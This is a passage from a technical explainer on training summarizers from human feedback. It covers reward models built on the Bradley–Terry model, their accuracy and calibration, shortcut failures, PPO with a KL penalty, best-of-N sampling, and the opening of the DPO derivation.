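Qu and colleagues mainly wanted to make training less sensitive to bad labels. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a later method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They randomly swapped the preferred and rejected summaries in 20%, 30% or 40% of the training pairs, then trained a small extra network to give doubtful pairs less weight.

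With 20% of the labels reversed, the network gave intact pairs an average weight of 0.72 and reversed pairs 0.33. At 40%, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41, so the weights separated the two groups much less clearly. An AI judge preferred the new method's summaries to ordinary DPO's in about 61% of cases at every noise level, preferred ordinary DPO's in 8.5% to 14%, and rated the rest as ties. The best rival method nearly matched the new one at 30% noise but did worse at 20% and 40%.

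These experiments treat the original labels as correct, although labelers disagreed with researchers on 27% of them. If the reversals are independent of those disagreements, reversing 20% of the labels lowers agreement with researchers from 73% to about 64%, and reversing 40% lowers it to about 55%, barely better than guessing. Random reversals also differ from real mistakes because they are as likely to affect an obvious pair as a close one, whereas labelers seldom prefer a plainly terrible summary. A method that detects random reversals may therefore be much worse at finding real labeling errors.

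The confidence scores might be a better guide to real uncertainty, but Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, used them only to select data. He trained only on comparisons that had a confidence score and found that these scores were spread almost evenly over the scale, so many pairs must have seemed close to the labelers. To decide how much each pair should count, he trained a reward model and measured the gap between its scores for the two summaries. Pairs with a small gap counted more than pairs with a large one.

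Most of the benefit came from the close pairs. Rho measured the benefit as a net win rate, the share of wins minus the share of losses, against the model before preference training. Giving more weight to close pairs produced a net win rate of 80% to 83%, compared with 42% to 45% for ordinary DPO. Giving less weight to easy pairs without giving more to close ones produced only 48% to 52%. This fits the OpenAI team's experience that uncertain labels were worth keeping, although a small gap between a reward model's scores is different from a labeler's doubt.

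Rho also ran a stress test in which he reversed the labels of pairs with a large gap until the reversed pairs made up 30% of the data. These pairs caused huge, unstable updates when the weights had no limit, but the version with a limit trained about as steadily as ordinary DPO. Rho intended the test as a worst case and did not present it as a model of how labelers make mistakes.

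## Training and checking the reward model

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each individual summary, but the labelers only chose between summaries. Stiennon and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to infer scores from those choices. The model assigns a number r(x, y) to a summary y of a post x.

### From choices to a loss

The team assumed that the log odds of a labeler preferring one summary to another equal the difference between their rewards. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 75% chance means odds of 3 to 1 and log odds of ln 3, or about 1.1. If p is the probability that a labeler prefers summary A to summary B of the same post, the assumption is

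$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = r(x, A) - r(x, B)$$

Solving for p gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, and the probability moves toward 0 or 1 as the gap between the rewards grows. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in a 1952 paper on paired comparisons.

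The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

Suppose the model gives summary A a reward of 1.2 and summary B a reward of 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model predicts that a labeler will choose A with probability σ(0.8), or 69%. If the labeler chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the labeler chooses B, which the model gave a 31% chance, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

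Each training step raises the reward of the summary the labeler chose relative to the reward of the other. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave to the rejected summary, which is 0.31 if the labeler chose A and 0.69 if the labeler chose B. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly and confidently therefore have almost no effect.

The loss also accounts for disagreement among labelers. If many labelers judged this pair and 69% chose A, the average loss would be lowest at a gap of 0.8. A wider gap would lower the loss on the majority's votes but raise it by more on the minority's. For the two summaries of the wedding post, which split seven labelers four to three, the best gap is ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Most pairs in the data have only one label, so the model has to learn such gaps from many similar pairs.

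The conference version of the paper by Stiennon and colleagues omits the formula's minus sign, which appears in the preprint. Minimizing the formula without that sign would train a model to give the rejected summaries higher scores.

### Where zero lies

If the model added 5 to both rewards in the example, they would become 6.2 and 5.4. The difference would still be 0.8, so the prediction and the loss would not change. The comparisons therefore cannot determine where zero lies on the reward scale. Doubling both rewards, however, would increase the difference to 1.6 and raise the predicted probability to 83%, so the comparisons do determine the size of the units.

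Huang and colleagues trained four reward models with 2.8 billion parameters that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. Their average rewards had a standard deviation of about 2.4, but their accuracy varied by only 0.3 percentage points.

After training, the OpenAI team shifted all rewards by a constant so that the reference summaries averaged 0. Huang and colleagues did the same by scoring every reference summary in the supervised dataset and building the average into the model's output layer as a fixed offset. The shift doesn't change how the model ranks summaries, but it makes the rewards easier to interpret. A reward of 1 means that a labeler would prefer the summary to one for the same post with a reward of 0 about 73% of the time.

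That last condition matters because labelers never compared summaries of different posts. The model could add 3 to the score of every summary of one post and nothing to the scores for another without changing its loss. Shifting every score in the dataset by the same amount can't remove such differences. In two examples that Huang and colleagues print, their largest reward model scores the poster's own summary −1.66 on one post and 1.34 on the other. The second summary may be better, but the comparisons alone are not enough to establish that.

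### Is one number per summary enough?

The reward model gives each summary a single number, so its predictions for some pairs determine its predictions for others, and labelers' actual choices may not fit this pattern. If A's reward is 0.8 above B's and B's is 0.5 above C's, the model has to predict that labelers will choose A over C 79% of the time, even if no one has compared them.

Choice theorists have known for decades that this rule tends to fail when two options are nearly identical. People compare such options on the few details that differ, and the better one wins more often than its overall appeal would suggest. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found this pattern on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between the answers of two chatbots. In votes between versions of the same chatbot, the log odds were 1.37 times as large as the chatbots'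 scores implied.

The group then ran a similar test on about 177,000 of the comparisons OpenAI released, from both the training and validation files. When both summaries came from the same policy, the log odds were 1.17 times as large as a shared scale would give, with an interval of 1.08 to 1.24. In the example above, that would turn a 69% preference into 72%. The result is more credible because Bakshi and colleagues fixed their method before looking at the outcome. However, the effect did not hold up in the training comparisons alone, and they consider the question unresolved for reward models. Even if the effect is real, an error of three percentage points is small compared with the disagreement among labelers.

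### Turning a summarizer into a reward model

The reward model started as a copy of the supervised model, which had already learned to process Reddit posts and their summaries. A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and its last layer converts that list into probabilities for the next token. The team added a new output layer, called a linear head, that converts the list h into a single number instead:

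$$r(x, y) = w \cdot h + b$$

Each entry in the list has its own weight in w, and b is a constant that the team can use to shift the average. The weights start out random, with a variance of 1/(d + 1), where d is the length of the list. Huang and colleagues call this formula a typo because OpenAI's code uses 1/√(d + 1). But the code's number is a standard deviation, and its square is 1/(d + 1), so the two agree if the paper was giving the variance, as is usual in this notation.

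A model of this type processes text from left to right, so only the last token's list can reflect the entire summary. Huang and colleagues read the reward at the end-of-text token, following OpenAI's code. The head also produces a number at every other token, but these numbers are meaningless because the loss never uses them. In one example from the reproduction, a summary that ends "leave me alone?" has scores of about −4 to −7 at most of its tokens and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Reading the score one word too early would give a very different result, and a summary with no end-of-text token has no valid score.

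The OpenAI team trained each reward model for one epoch with 64 comparisons per update, or about 1,000 updates for the final models. It tried at least seven learning rates and chose 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ for the 1.3B model and 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 6.7B model. It also repeated the training with 3 to 10 random seeds and kept the model that did best on the validation posts set aside for development. The seed determines the order of the comparisons and the head's starting weights, and the team found that both affected the result.

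Huang and colleagues reported all four of their seeds instead of choosing the best. Overall accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. At that spread, the best of ten seeds would beat the average by about half a point, partly through luck on the validation set. Choosing among seeds costs less than collecting more labels, but it probably explains little of the original reward model's quality.

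They also checked whether the separate reward model was needed. DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, and a reward can be calculated from how much more likely a summary has become since supervised training. With the same data in the same order, this reward predicted labelers' choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. One possible reason is that a reward model can change its reward easily through its linear head, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens to get the same effect.

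### More comparisons or a larger model

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons to find out what limits their accuracy. Accuracy is the share of validation comparisons in which the model gives the higher reward to the summary that the labeler chose. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

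At these rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds 3.3 points, and going from 1.3 to 6.7 billion parameters adds a little over 4. Matching the benefit of doubling the model's size would take about three times as many comparisons. The same gain also takes more new comparisons as the dataset grows, because doubling a set of 8,000 requires 8,000 more and doubling a set of 64,000 would require 64,000 more.

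The 6.7B model trained on all the data came close to the accuracy of a single person, but a group of people did better. Accuracy can't keep improving at the same rate forever, because no model can predict the random part of a labeler's choice.

The figure for extra data may also be specific to this dataset. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested four other preference datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples and found that, for most of them, training on more examples didn't improve accuracy on most tasks. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, more data sometimes made the results worse. The paper also notes that another group still saw improvements at 2.9 million examples. The OpenAI numbers are therefore a poor guide to how many comparisons a new project should collect.

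### How accurate the reproduction was

The reproduction by Huang and colleagues gives the most detailed public record of how well such models predict the labelers. The table shows their average results over four seeds on the Reddit part of the validation file:

| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Lowest accuracy in any batch | Highest accuracy in any batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.8% | 50.8% | 77.1% |
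| Pythia 2.8B | 66.9% | 58.8% | 75.7% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 68.9% | 63.4% | 77.1% |

Overall accuracy rises by about 2.2 points per doubling of model size, close to OpenAI's 1.8, even though the pretrained models, learning rate and number of comparisons all differed. This is good evidence for the original finding that larger reward models are better. The absolute accuracies are harder to compare because the validation file includes many kinds of summary pairs that the training file lacks.

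The 1B model did no better than chance on one batch, but on another it was right more than three-quarters of the time and beat both larger models. OpenAI documented little about what each batch contained, so the reason is unclear. Some batches probably had more pairs in which the two summaries were similar in quality, which people also find difficult to judge. A reward model's accuracy on these data depends so much on the choice of pairs that a difference of a few points between two papers may mean very little.

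Accuracy also varied with the labeler's confidence, which was recorded on OpenAI's 9-point scale, where both ends mean high confidence. The 6.9B model was right on 79.5% of the comparisons marked 1 and 76.5% of those marked 9, but on only about 58% to 59% of those marked 4 or 6. This pattern is expected, with the model and the labelers finding the same pairs difficult. Huang and colleagues were puzzled that the model did so well at 1 because they took that mark to mean very low confidence.

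As another check, Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the same pairs. Its choices matched those of the 2.8B and 6.9B reward models 73% and 77% of the time, but matched the 1B model's only about 40% of the time. They concluded that the smallest model had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's. The test may instead have been faulty, because it is odd for a model to predict people's choices better than chance but GPT-3.5's worse than chance.

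### Whether the probabilities are right

Accuracy depends only on which summary has the higher reward. Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference, so it matters whether the reward model is well calibrated, meaning that its predictions match the real frequencies. For example, when it predicts a 69% chance that people will prefer one summary to another, they should do so about 69% of the time.

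*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used OpenAI's comparisons to test whether a reward model's confidence matched its accuracy. The model had 417 million parameters and was built on a small version of the language model Gopher. The researchers sorted its predictions into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's confidence with its accuracy. They found the model well calibrated, and calibration improved with more data and larger models.

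Huang and colleagues were less satisfied with the calibration of their Pythia models. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two rewards, but it did not match the predicted probabilities well. They suspected that the variety of the validation set was the cause. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 2022 study drew its test comparisons from the same release. The two groups also used different pretrained models and training settings, and either difference could be responsible. Good calibration seems possible with these comparisons, but the loss does not guarantee it.

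### Improved summaries and deliberately bad ones

High accuracy on ordinary comparisons doesn't show what a reward model has learned or how it will score unfamiliar kinds of summaries. The team therefore built several extra tests in which it believed it knew which summary was better.

In one test of the reward model, labelers made small edits to improve summaries written by the original posters or by supervised models. Other labelers then compared the two versions without knowing which had been edited. In another test, the researchers reversed the roles of the people in a summary, like changing "she left him" to "he left her". A score like ROUGE that counts single words can't detect such a change if the words stay the same.

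The main text of the paper and its appendix give slightly different results for these tests, and the paper doesn't explain why:

| Test | Where reported | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model | Other labelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the edited summary | Main text | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Chose the edited summary | Appendix | 81.2% | 83.7% | 85.6% |
| Chose the summary with the correct roles | Main text | 92.9% | 97.2% | not reported |
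| Chose the summary with the correct roles | Appendix | 93.1% | 97.4% | not reported |

In both sets of numbers, the larger model chose the edited summary almost as often as people did, although it gave too little credit to edits that shortened a summary. People rejected about 15% of the edits, presumably because labelers can disagree about whether an edit is an improvement.

Despite the similar rates, the 6.7B model and the labeler often disagreed about individual summaries. According to the appendix, they made the same choice on 76.7% of the edited pairs. They would have agreed on about 74% if each had accepted edits at its own rate, independently of the other. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 76.7% leaves out pairs on which the labeler was uncertain. Still, the model seems to have rejected mostly different edits from the ones that people rejected.

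Some of the edits changed only a word or two. In a summary about a crush on a girl the writer hadn't seen for four years, a labeler changed the text to make clear that he still liked her. The reward rose by 0.64, which predicts that 65% of labelers would prefer the new version. In another summary, about a friend who smashes the writer's phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula, a labeler's correction lowered the reward by the same amount. The team picked these examples at random from small edits that moved the reward by more than 0.5, so the examples show that the model can respond strongly to one word, but not that it usually does.

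The remaining tests used crude summaries that the researchers built using rules. The table gives the share of pairs in which the reward model scored the intended winner higher, as reported in the appendix.

| Intended winner | Intended loser | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Three random sentences in their original order | The same sentences, shuffled | 60.8% | 76.1% |
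| Post's title | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Post's title | Title of a random post from the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Post's title | The title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Poster's summary of an r/tifu post | The same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |
| Poster's summary | First three sentences of the post | 63.0% | 56.4% |
| Poster's summary | Three random sentences of the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |

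Both models almost always identified whether a title belonged to the post, and they often identified whether sentences were in a sensible order. They did much worse when the bad summary was on topic but included too much or repeated itself.

Adding the question "What should I do?" to summaries of r/tifu posts raised the 1.3B reward model's score about two-thirds of the time, even though the question makes no sense on that forum, where people don't ask for advice. The 6.7B model made the same mistake about a quarter of the time. This is probably because most posts in the dataset come from relationship forums, where writers usually want advice and a good summary often ends with a question. The 1.3B model seems to have learned that such endings are good without learning when they are appropriate.

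The larger model was more accurate on average, but it seemed more vulnerable to some kinds of bad summary. It gave the repeated title a higher score than the single title in 42% of cases, compared with 15% for the smaller model. It also less often scored the poster's summary above three sentences copied from the post. Labelers rated copied openings poorly on Reddit posts, so scoring the copied sentences higher was probably a real error, though the team did not report which summary people chose in these pairs.

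Later researchers have found the same weakness in newer reward models. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, describe it as reliance on shortcuts, which are features that happen to go with the preferred answer in the training data, such as length or an agreeable tone. A model that uses a shortcut does well on similar data but fails where the feature no longer goes with the preferred answer, as on r/tifu. They add terms to the loss that discourage rewards from varying with known shortcuts, which improved accuracy on several unfamiliar test sets. This method requires someone to identify the shortcuts first, and few people would have thought of the question "What should I do?" before seeing the test results.

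*reWordBench* (2025) tested how consistently newer reward models judge text when the wording changes but the meaning, or at least the correct ranking, stays the same. Leading models lost a lot of accuracy after even minor changes, and some fell well below chance. Training a model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on a difficult part of RewardBench. Good results on a standard test are therefore weak evidence that a reward model will correctly judge unusual text, which reinforcement learning tends to produce.

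### Comparing the reward model with simpler measures

A reward model is expensive, so the team also checked whether something simpler could predict labelers' choices just as well. It tried four cheap measures:

- ROUGE, the word overlap with the poster's summary.
- Length, with the longer summary counted as the better one.
- Copying, the share of word pairs in the summary that appear in the same order in the post.
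- Log probability, which counts a summary as better if a supervised model considers it more likely.

Each comparison used two summaries from the same model at a temperature of 0.7, so a measure could not do well just by distinguishing one model's summaries from another's. This also made the task harder than most, because summaries from one model tend to be similar in quality. The table shows how often each measure agreed with a labeler, plus or minus one standard error.

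| Measure | 1.3B supervised model's summaries | 6.7B supervised model's summaries | 6.7B human-feedback model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another labeler | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 60.4% ± 5.9 |
| 6.7B reward model | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 62.3% ± 2.1 |
| 1.3B reward model | 65.8% ± 2.0 | 67.5% ± 1.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |
| ROUGE | 57.7% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 49.9% ± 2.1 |
| Length | 54.4% ± 1.3 | 56.9% ± 0.6 | 55.8% ± 2.2 |
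| Copying | 58.0% ± 1.2 | 56.4% ± 0.6 | 52.7% ± 2.1 |
| Log probability, 1.3B supervised model | 58.7% ± 2.0 | 54.5% ± 1.2 | 48.0% ± 2.2 |
| Log probability, 6.7B supervised model | 61.9% ± 2.1 | 54.3% ± 1.2 | 47.3% ± 2.2 |

The 6.7B reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler did. On the 1.3B supervised model's summaries, it agreed with the researchers 78% of the time, the same rate as individual labelers. This result matters more because the researchers' judgment was the standard for the project. A group of at least three labelers agreed with the researchers 84% of the time. The reward model may have matched individual labelers partly because it learned from the choices of many people.

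ROUGE needs a human-written summary of every post. It was hardly better than the amount of copying or the length of a summary at predicting which of two summaries people preferred when the supervised models wrote them, and no better than guessing when the human-feedback model did. The team also got poor results when it optimized ROUGE directly.

Log probability did even worse, partly because it favors short summaries. Each extra token multiplies a summary's probability by a number below one. The longer summary had the lower log probability in about 70% of pairs, but labelers slightly preferred longer summaries. Using a larger supervised model did not reliably fix the problem. Beam search and other methods that look for the most likely summary may therefore not find the one people prefer.

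Most of the measures did worse on the human-feedback model's summaries than on the supervised models', and only length did about the same. The reward model's agreement with labelers fell from about 70% to 62%, though it had not necessarily become worse at judging summaries. Training had removed many of the obviously bad summaries, and the remaining differences were harder to judge. Labelers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time on these summaries, though that figure has a large standard error.

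The two reward models also agreed less often on summaries from the human-feedback model, ranking 71% of pairs the same way, compared with 79% for summaries from a supervised model. Although both learned from the same comparisons, at least one must be wrong whenever they rank a pair differently, and training a policy against only one of them doesn't reveal which.

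## Optimizing the summarizer with PPO

Once Stiennon and colleagues had a reward model, they could train a summarizer on posts without any new labels. They trained 1.3B and 6.7B models this way, each against a reward model of the same size.

### The reward and its penalty

The full reward for a summary y of a post x was the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

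Here r is the score, π is the policy being trained, and π_SFT is the supervised model, which stays fixed. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from the supervised model, and the team set it to 0.05 in both main runs. The log ratio averaged over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, so researchers call this term the KL penalty.

The final 6.7B policy had a divergence of 14 nats from the supervised model. Its average penalty was therefore 0.05 × 14, or 0.7, which turns a score of 2.0 into a reward of 1.3. The 1.3B policy diverged further, by 18 nats, so its average penalty was 0.9.

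Fourteen nats means that a typical summary from the policy is about 1.2 million (e¹⁴) times as likely under the policy as under the supervised model. The ratio multiplies across tokens, so a 40-token summary reaches it with an average factor of 1.4 per token, which doesn't require a complete change of style.

Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty, and they are easier to see if the log ratio is split in two:

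$$-\beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} = -\beta \ln \pi(y \mid x) + \beta \ln \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)$$

The term with π rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many summaries. Without this entropy bonus, a policy can settle early on one kind of summary and stop trying others. The term with π_SFT lowers the reward for text that the supervised model would rarely write, which keeps the policy close to text for which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

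With β set to 0.05, the penalty for moving away from the supervised model is small. If the policy always wrote one particular summary, to which the supervised model gave a probability of one in a hundred, the penalty would be only 0.05 × 4.6, or 0.23. This discourages such a collapse, but any score gain above 0.23 would outweigh it. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the supervised model and get higher scores, though not necessarily write better summaries.

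### One round of PPO

A program can't improve the policy by differentiating the reward directly, because picking a token is a discrete choice. The team used an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had developed at OpenAI and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. For summaries, one round of PPO has five steps:

1. The policy writes a summary for each post in a batch.
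2. The reward model scores each finished summary.
3. The program computes the KL penalty for each token and adds the score to the last token's reward.
4. The value network predicts, at each token, how much reward is still to come. The program uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, meaning how much better or worse things turned out than expected.
5. The program makes four passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering that of tokens with a negative one. It also trains the value network to predict better.

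The penalty is easy to divide among tokens because the log of a product is a sum of logs. Suppose the policy gives the word "cycling" a probability of 0.6 and the supervised model gives it 0.3. The log ratio is ln 2, or about 0.69, which is multiplied by the penalty coefficient of 0.05, so this word lowers the reward by about 0.035. If the policy gives the next word 0.2 and the supervised model gives it 0.4, that word raises the reward by the same amount. The reward model's score can't be divided this way because it applies only to the whole summary.

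### Working out which tokens helped

The value network speeds up learning by estimating how a summary's expected final score changes from one token to the next. If every token received the same credit for the final score, a well-chosen word in a bad summary would become less likely along with the words that made it bad. These errors would average out only slowly, over many samples.

If V is the network's prediction and R is the reward at a single token, the surprise at token t is

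$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Suppose the network predicts a further reward of 1.0 before the word "cycling" and 1.4 after it. The word cost 0.035, so the surprise is −0.035 + 1.4 − 1.0, or 0.365. The estimated advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with shrinking weights:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

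The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. The team set it to 1, which means no discount. With a lower value, a good final score would count for less at the start of a long summary than at the start of a short one. Lambert adds that without a discount, the algorithm can treat all the tokens as a single action, which suits a reward given for the whole text.

The other setting, λ, determines how much the advantage relies on the value network. At 0, the advantage would depend only on the network's next prediction, which is steady but wrong whenever the network is wrong. At 1, it would depend on the reward the summary received, which is correct on average but noisy, because every later word affects it. The team used 0.95. In a 40-token summary, a prediction error at the last token therefore adds about 14% of its size to the first token's advantage, and half its size to the advantage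 of a token 13 or 14 places before the last.

### The clipped step

Writing and scoring summaries takes a lot of computation, so using each batch for several updates is more efficient. But the advantages are estimated for the policy that wrote the batch, so they become less reliable as the policy changes. Schulman and colleagues found that taking repeated steps on the same data with the ordinary policy gradient method often changed the policy by destructively large amounts.

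PPO limits these changes through the ratio ρ between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the batch. The algorithm maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. With ε at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.50 earns nothing more once its probability passes 0.60. A token with a negative advantage stops earning once it falls below 0.40. Taking the smaller of the two terms means that the clip only removes further gains. If a token with a negative advantage has become more likely by mistake, the full correction still applies. Lambert goes through the six possible cases, which come down to this:

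| Advantage | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Raise the probability | Raise the probability | No push |
| Negative | No push | Lower the probability | Lower the probability |

The clip does not stop large changes over a whole run. A token whose probability rose 20% in every batch would go from 0.01 to 0.50 in about 22 batches, and each of the team's runs had thousands of batches. Instead, the KL penalty limits the total distance from the supervised model.

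Schulman and colleagues tested the clip on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that random behavior got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 at 0.1 and 0.70 at 0.3. They also tried replacing the clip with a penalty on the KL divergence between the old and new policies, and the best version averaged 0.74. With no limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. These policies were tiny networks that controlled simulated joints, so the exact numbers are weak evidence about language models. Still, the 2024 reproduction by Huang and colleagues also used 0.2, and it worked for summaries.

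### Settings and cost

The team used nearly the same settings for both model sizes:

| Setting | 1.3B | 6.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty coefficient β | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Summaries written in training | 1 million | 1 million |
| Summaries per batch | 512 | 256 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Starting learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Final divergence from the supervised model | 18 nats | 14 nats |

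This comes to about 1,950 batches for the smaller model and 3,900 for the larger. The learning rate fell steadily over the run. The team chose its starting value from a few experiments and a rough extrapolation between model sizes, rather than searching systematically as it had for the other models, so better settings may exist.

The search was probably lighter because training was expensive. The 6.7B policy took about 320 GPU-days to train, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days. That is nearly 28 seconds of processor time per summary written in training. Stiennon and colleagues listed this expense among the study's main limitations.

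PPO takes a lot of computing resources, partly because it needs four large models at once: the policy, the value network, the reward model and the fixed supervised model. With 32-bit weights, a single 6.7B model takes about 27 gigabytes, and the two models being trained need several times that for gradients and other training state. Huang and colleagues trained their 6.9B policy in 2024 on machines with eight H100 processors each, and they still moved the reward model and the supervised model into ordinary computer memory.

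### Why the value network is separate

The team used separate networks for the policy and the value estimates. Sharing one network, as the 2019 study had done, would have saved memory, but in a test of both designs the policy with a separate value network reached a clearly higher reward.

Using a separate network also allowed the team to initialize it from the reward model, which had already learned much of what makes a good summary. The improvement may therefore come partly from this initialization and not only from protecting the policy against harmful updates. The test measured reward rather than people's judgments, but reward is a reasonable measure here because the value network is meant to help the policy increase it.

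Huang and colleagues found that a reward model's outputs before the end of a summary, which are meaningless, were almost always negative. A value network copied from the reward model starts with the same low predictions, so nearly any finished summary will at first look better than expected. Training corrects this, and the network gradually becomes something like a reward model for unfinished summaries.

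### Details from the 2024 reproduction

Published descriptions of PPO leave out many small choices that can determine whether a run works. Huang and colleagues recovered some of these from OpenAI's released code and models and worked out others by experiment.

**Unfinished summaries.** Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's released summarizer always finished within the length limit because training penalized summaries that didn't. In their account, the program sampled exactly 48 tokens, deleted everything after the first end-of-text token, and gave a fixed score of −1 to any summary without that token, since it had no valid score. The 2019 study had used a similar rule, and Huang and colleagues adopted it.

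A fixed score penalizes unfinished summaries only if finished ones usually score higher. In one of the reproduction's examples, a supervised model's finished summary scored −3.4, so an unfinished one would have scored higher. This matters less as training raises the scores, but anyone who copies the rule should check how summaries typically score at the start of training.

Huang and colleagues turned off dropout, a common training technique that switches off random parts of a neural network at each step so that it depends less on any one part. With dropout, the same policy gives the same token a slightly different probability each time. This makes the ratio in PPO's objective differ from 1 before the policy has changed, and adds random errors to the KL penalty.

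The reproduction whitened the advantages in each batch, rescaling them to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Some tokens therefore count as worse than average even in a batch where every summary scored well. The code for the 2019 study also rescaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1, without changing their average. When Huang and colleagues tried this, the policies wrote shorter summaries, and the GPT-3.5 judge preferred them less often. At equal lengths, the summaries were about as good with or without it, so a minor technical option can change the main result by changing the length of the summaries.

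The reproduction also includes an example of how PPO changes a summary. In the post, a 22-year-old man who has been with his girlfriend for five years can't stop thinking about a friend. The 1B supervised model's summary mentions only his feelings for the friend. The PPO summary adds the five-year relationship and the question of what to do, but it is clumsy and doesn't make clear which woman he says he loves. The 6.9B reward model scored the supervised summary at −3.4, the poster's own at −1.7 and the PPO summary at 2.9. Taken literally, the gap of 6.3 between the two models' summaries means that labelers would prefer the PPO version by odds of about 540 to 1. The PPO summary does cover more of the post, but such a lopsided preference is unlikely because labelers agree with one another only about 73% of the time.

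Most of the tokens in the trained models' summaries were still the ones the original pretrained model would have ranked first in the same position. The changes were mostly in how the summaries began and where they ended. Huang and colleagues took this as a sign that the ability to summarize comes mainly from pretraining.

### Keeping the best of N summaries

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which needs no further training. It had already supplied some of the summaries that labelers compared. The team sampled from the supervised model at a temperature of 0.7 and, in a later test, drew up to 2,048 summaries per post.

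Best-of-N has fewer settings than PPO, only N and the temperature. It also uses only the reward model's ranking of the summaries, so exaggerated gaps between scores don't change which one it picks. In PPO, the size of the gaps matters because it determines how large a KL penalty a higher score can outweigh.

The drawback of best-of-64 is that it has to write and score 64 summaries for every post. After about 15,600 posts, it has written as many summaries as a whole PPO run. PPO also needs computation for its training steps, so the break-even point comes later, but a widely used product would soon pass it. For a small research project, best-of-N may well be the better choice.

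Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers rated best-of-N and PPO summaries similarly when their average reward was the same, although the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. This suggests that PPO's main advantage was generating good summaries with less compute, not improving them in ways that best-of-N sampling couldn't.

### Training directly on the comparisons

PPO's complexity led researchers to look for a way to train the policy without it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced the most influential alternative, DPO, in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO has the same goal as PPO, a high reward with a KL penalty.

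The derivation starts from the fact that the best possible policy for this goal has a known formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why the formula holds, substitute it into the average penalized reward, which then becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

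Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero. The expression is therefore largest when the divergence is zero, which means π equals π*.

Suppose the supervised model gives each of two summaries a probability of 0.5, and one has a reward 0.1 higher than the other. With β at 0.05, the best policy makes the higher-reward summary e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the other, giving it a probability of 0.88. With β at 0.5, that summary is only 1.22 times as likely, and its probability is 0.55.

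No one can use the formula directly, because computing Z would require adding up every possible summary. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

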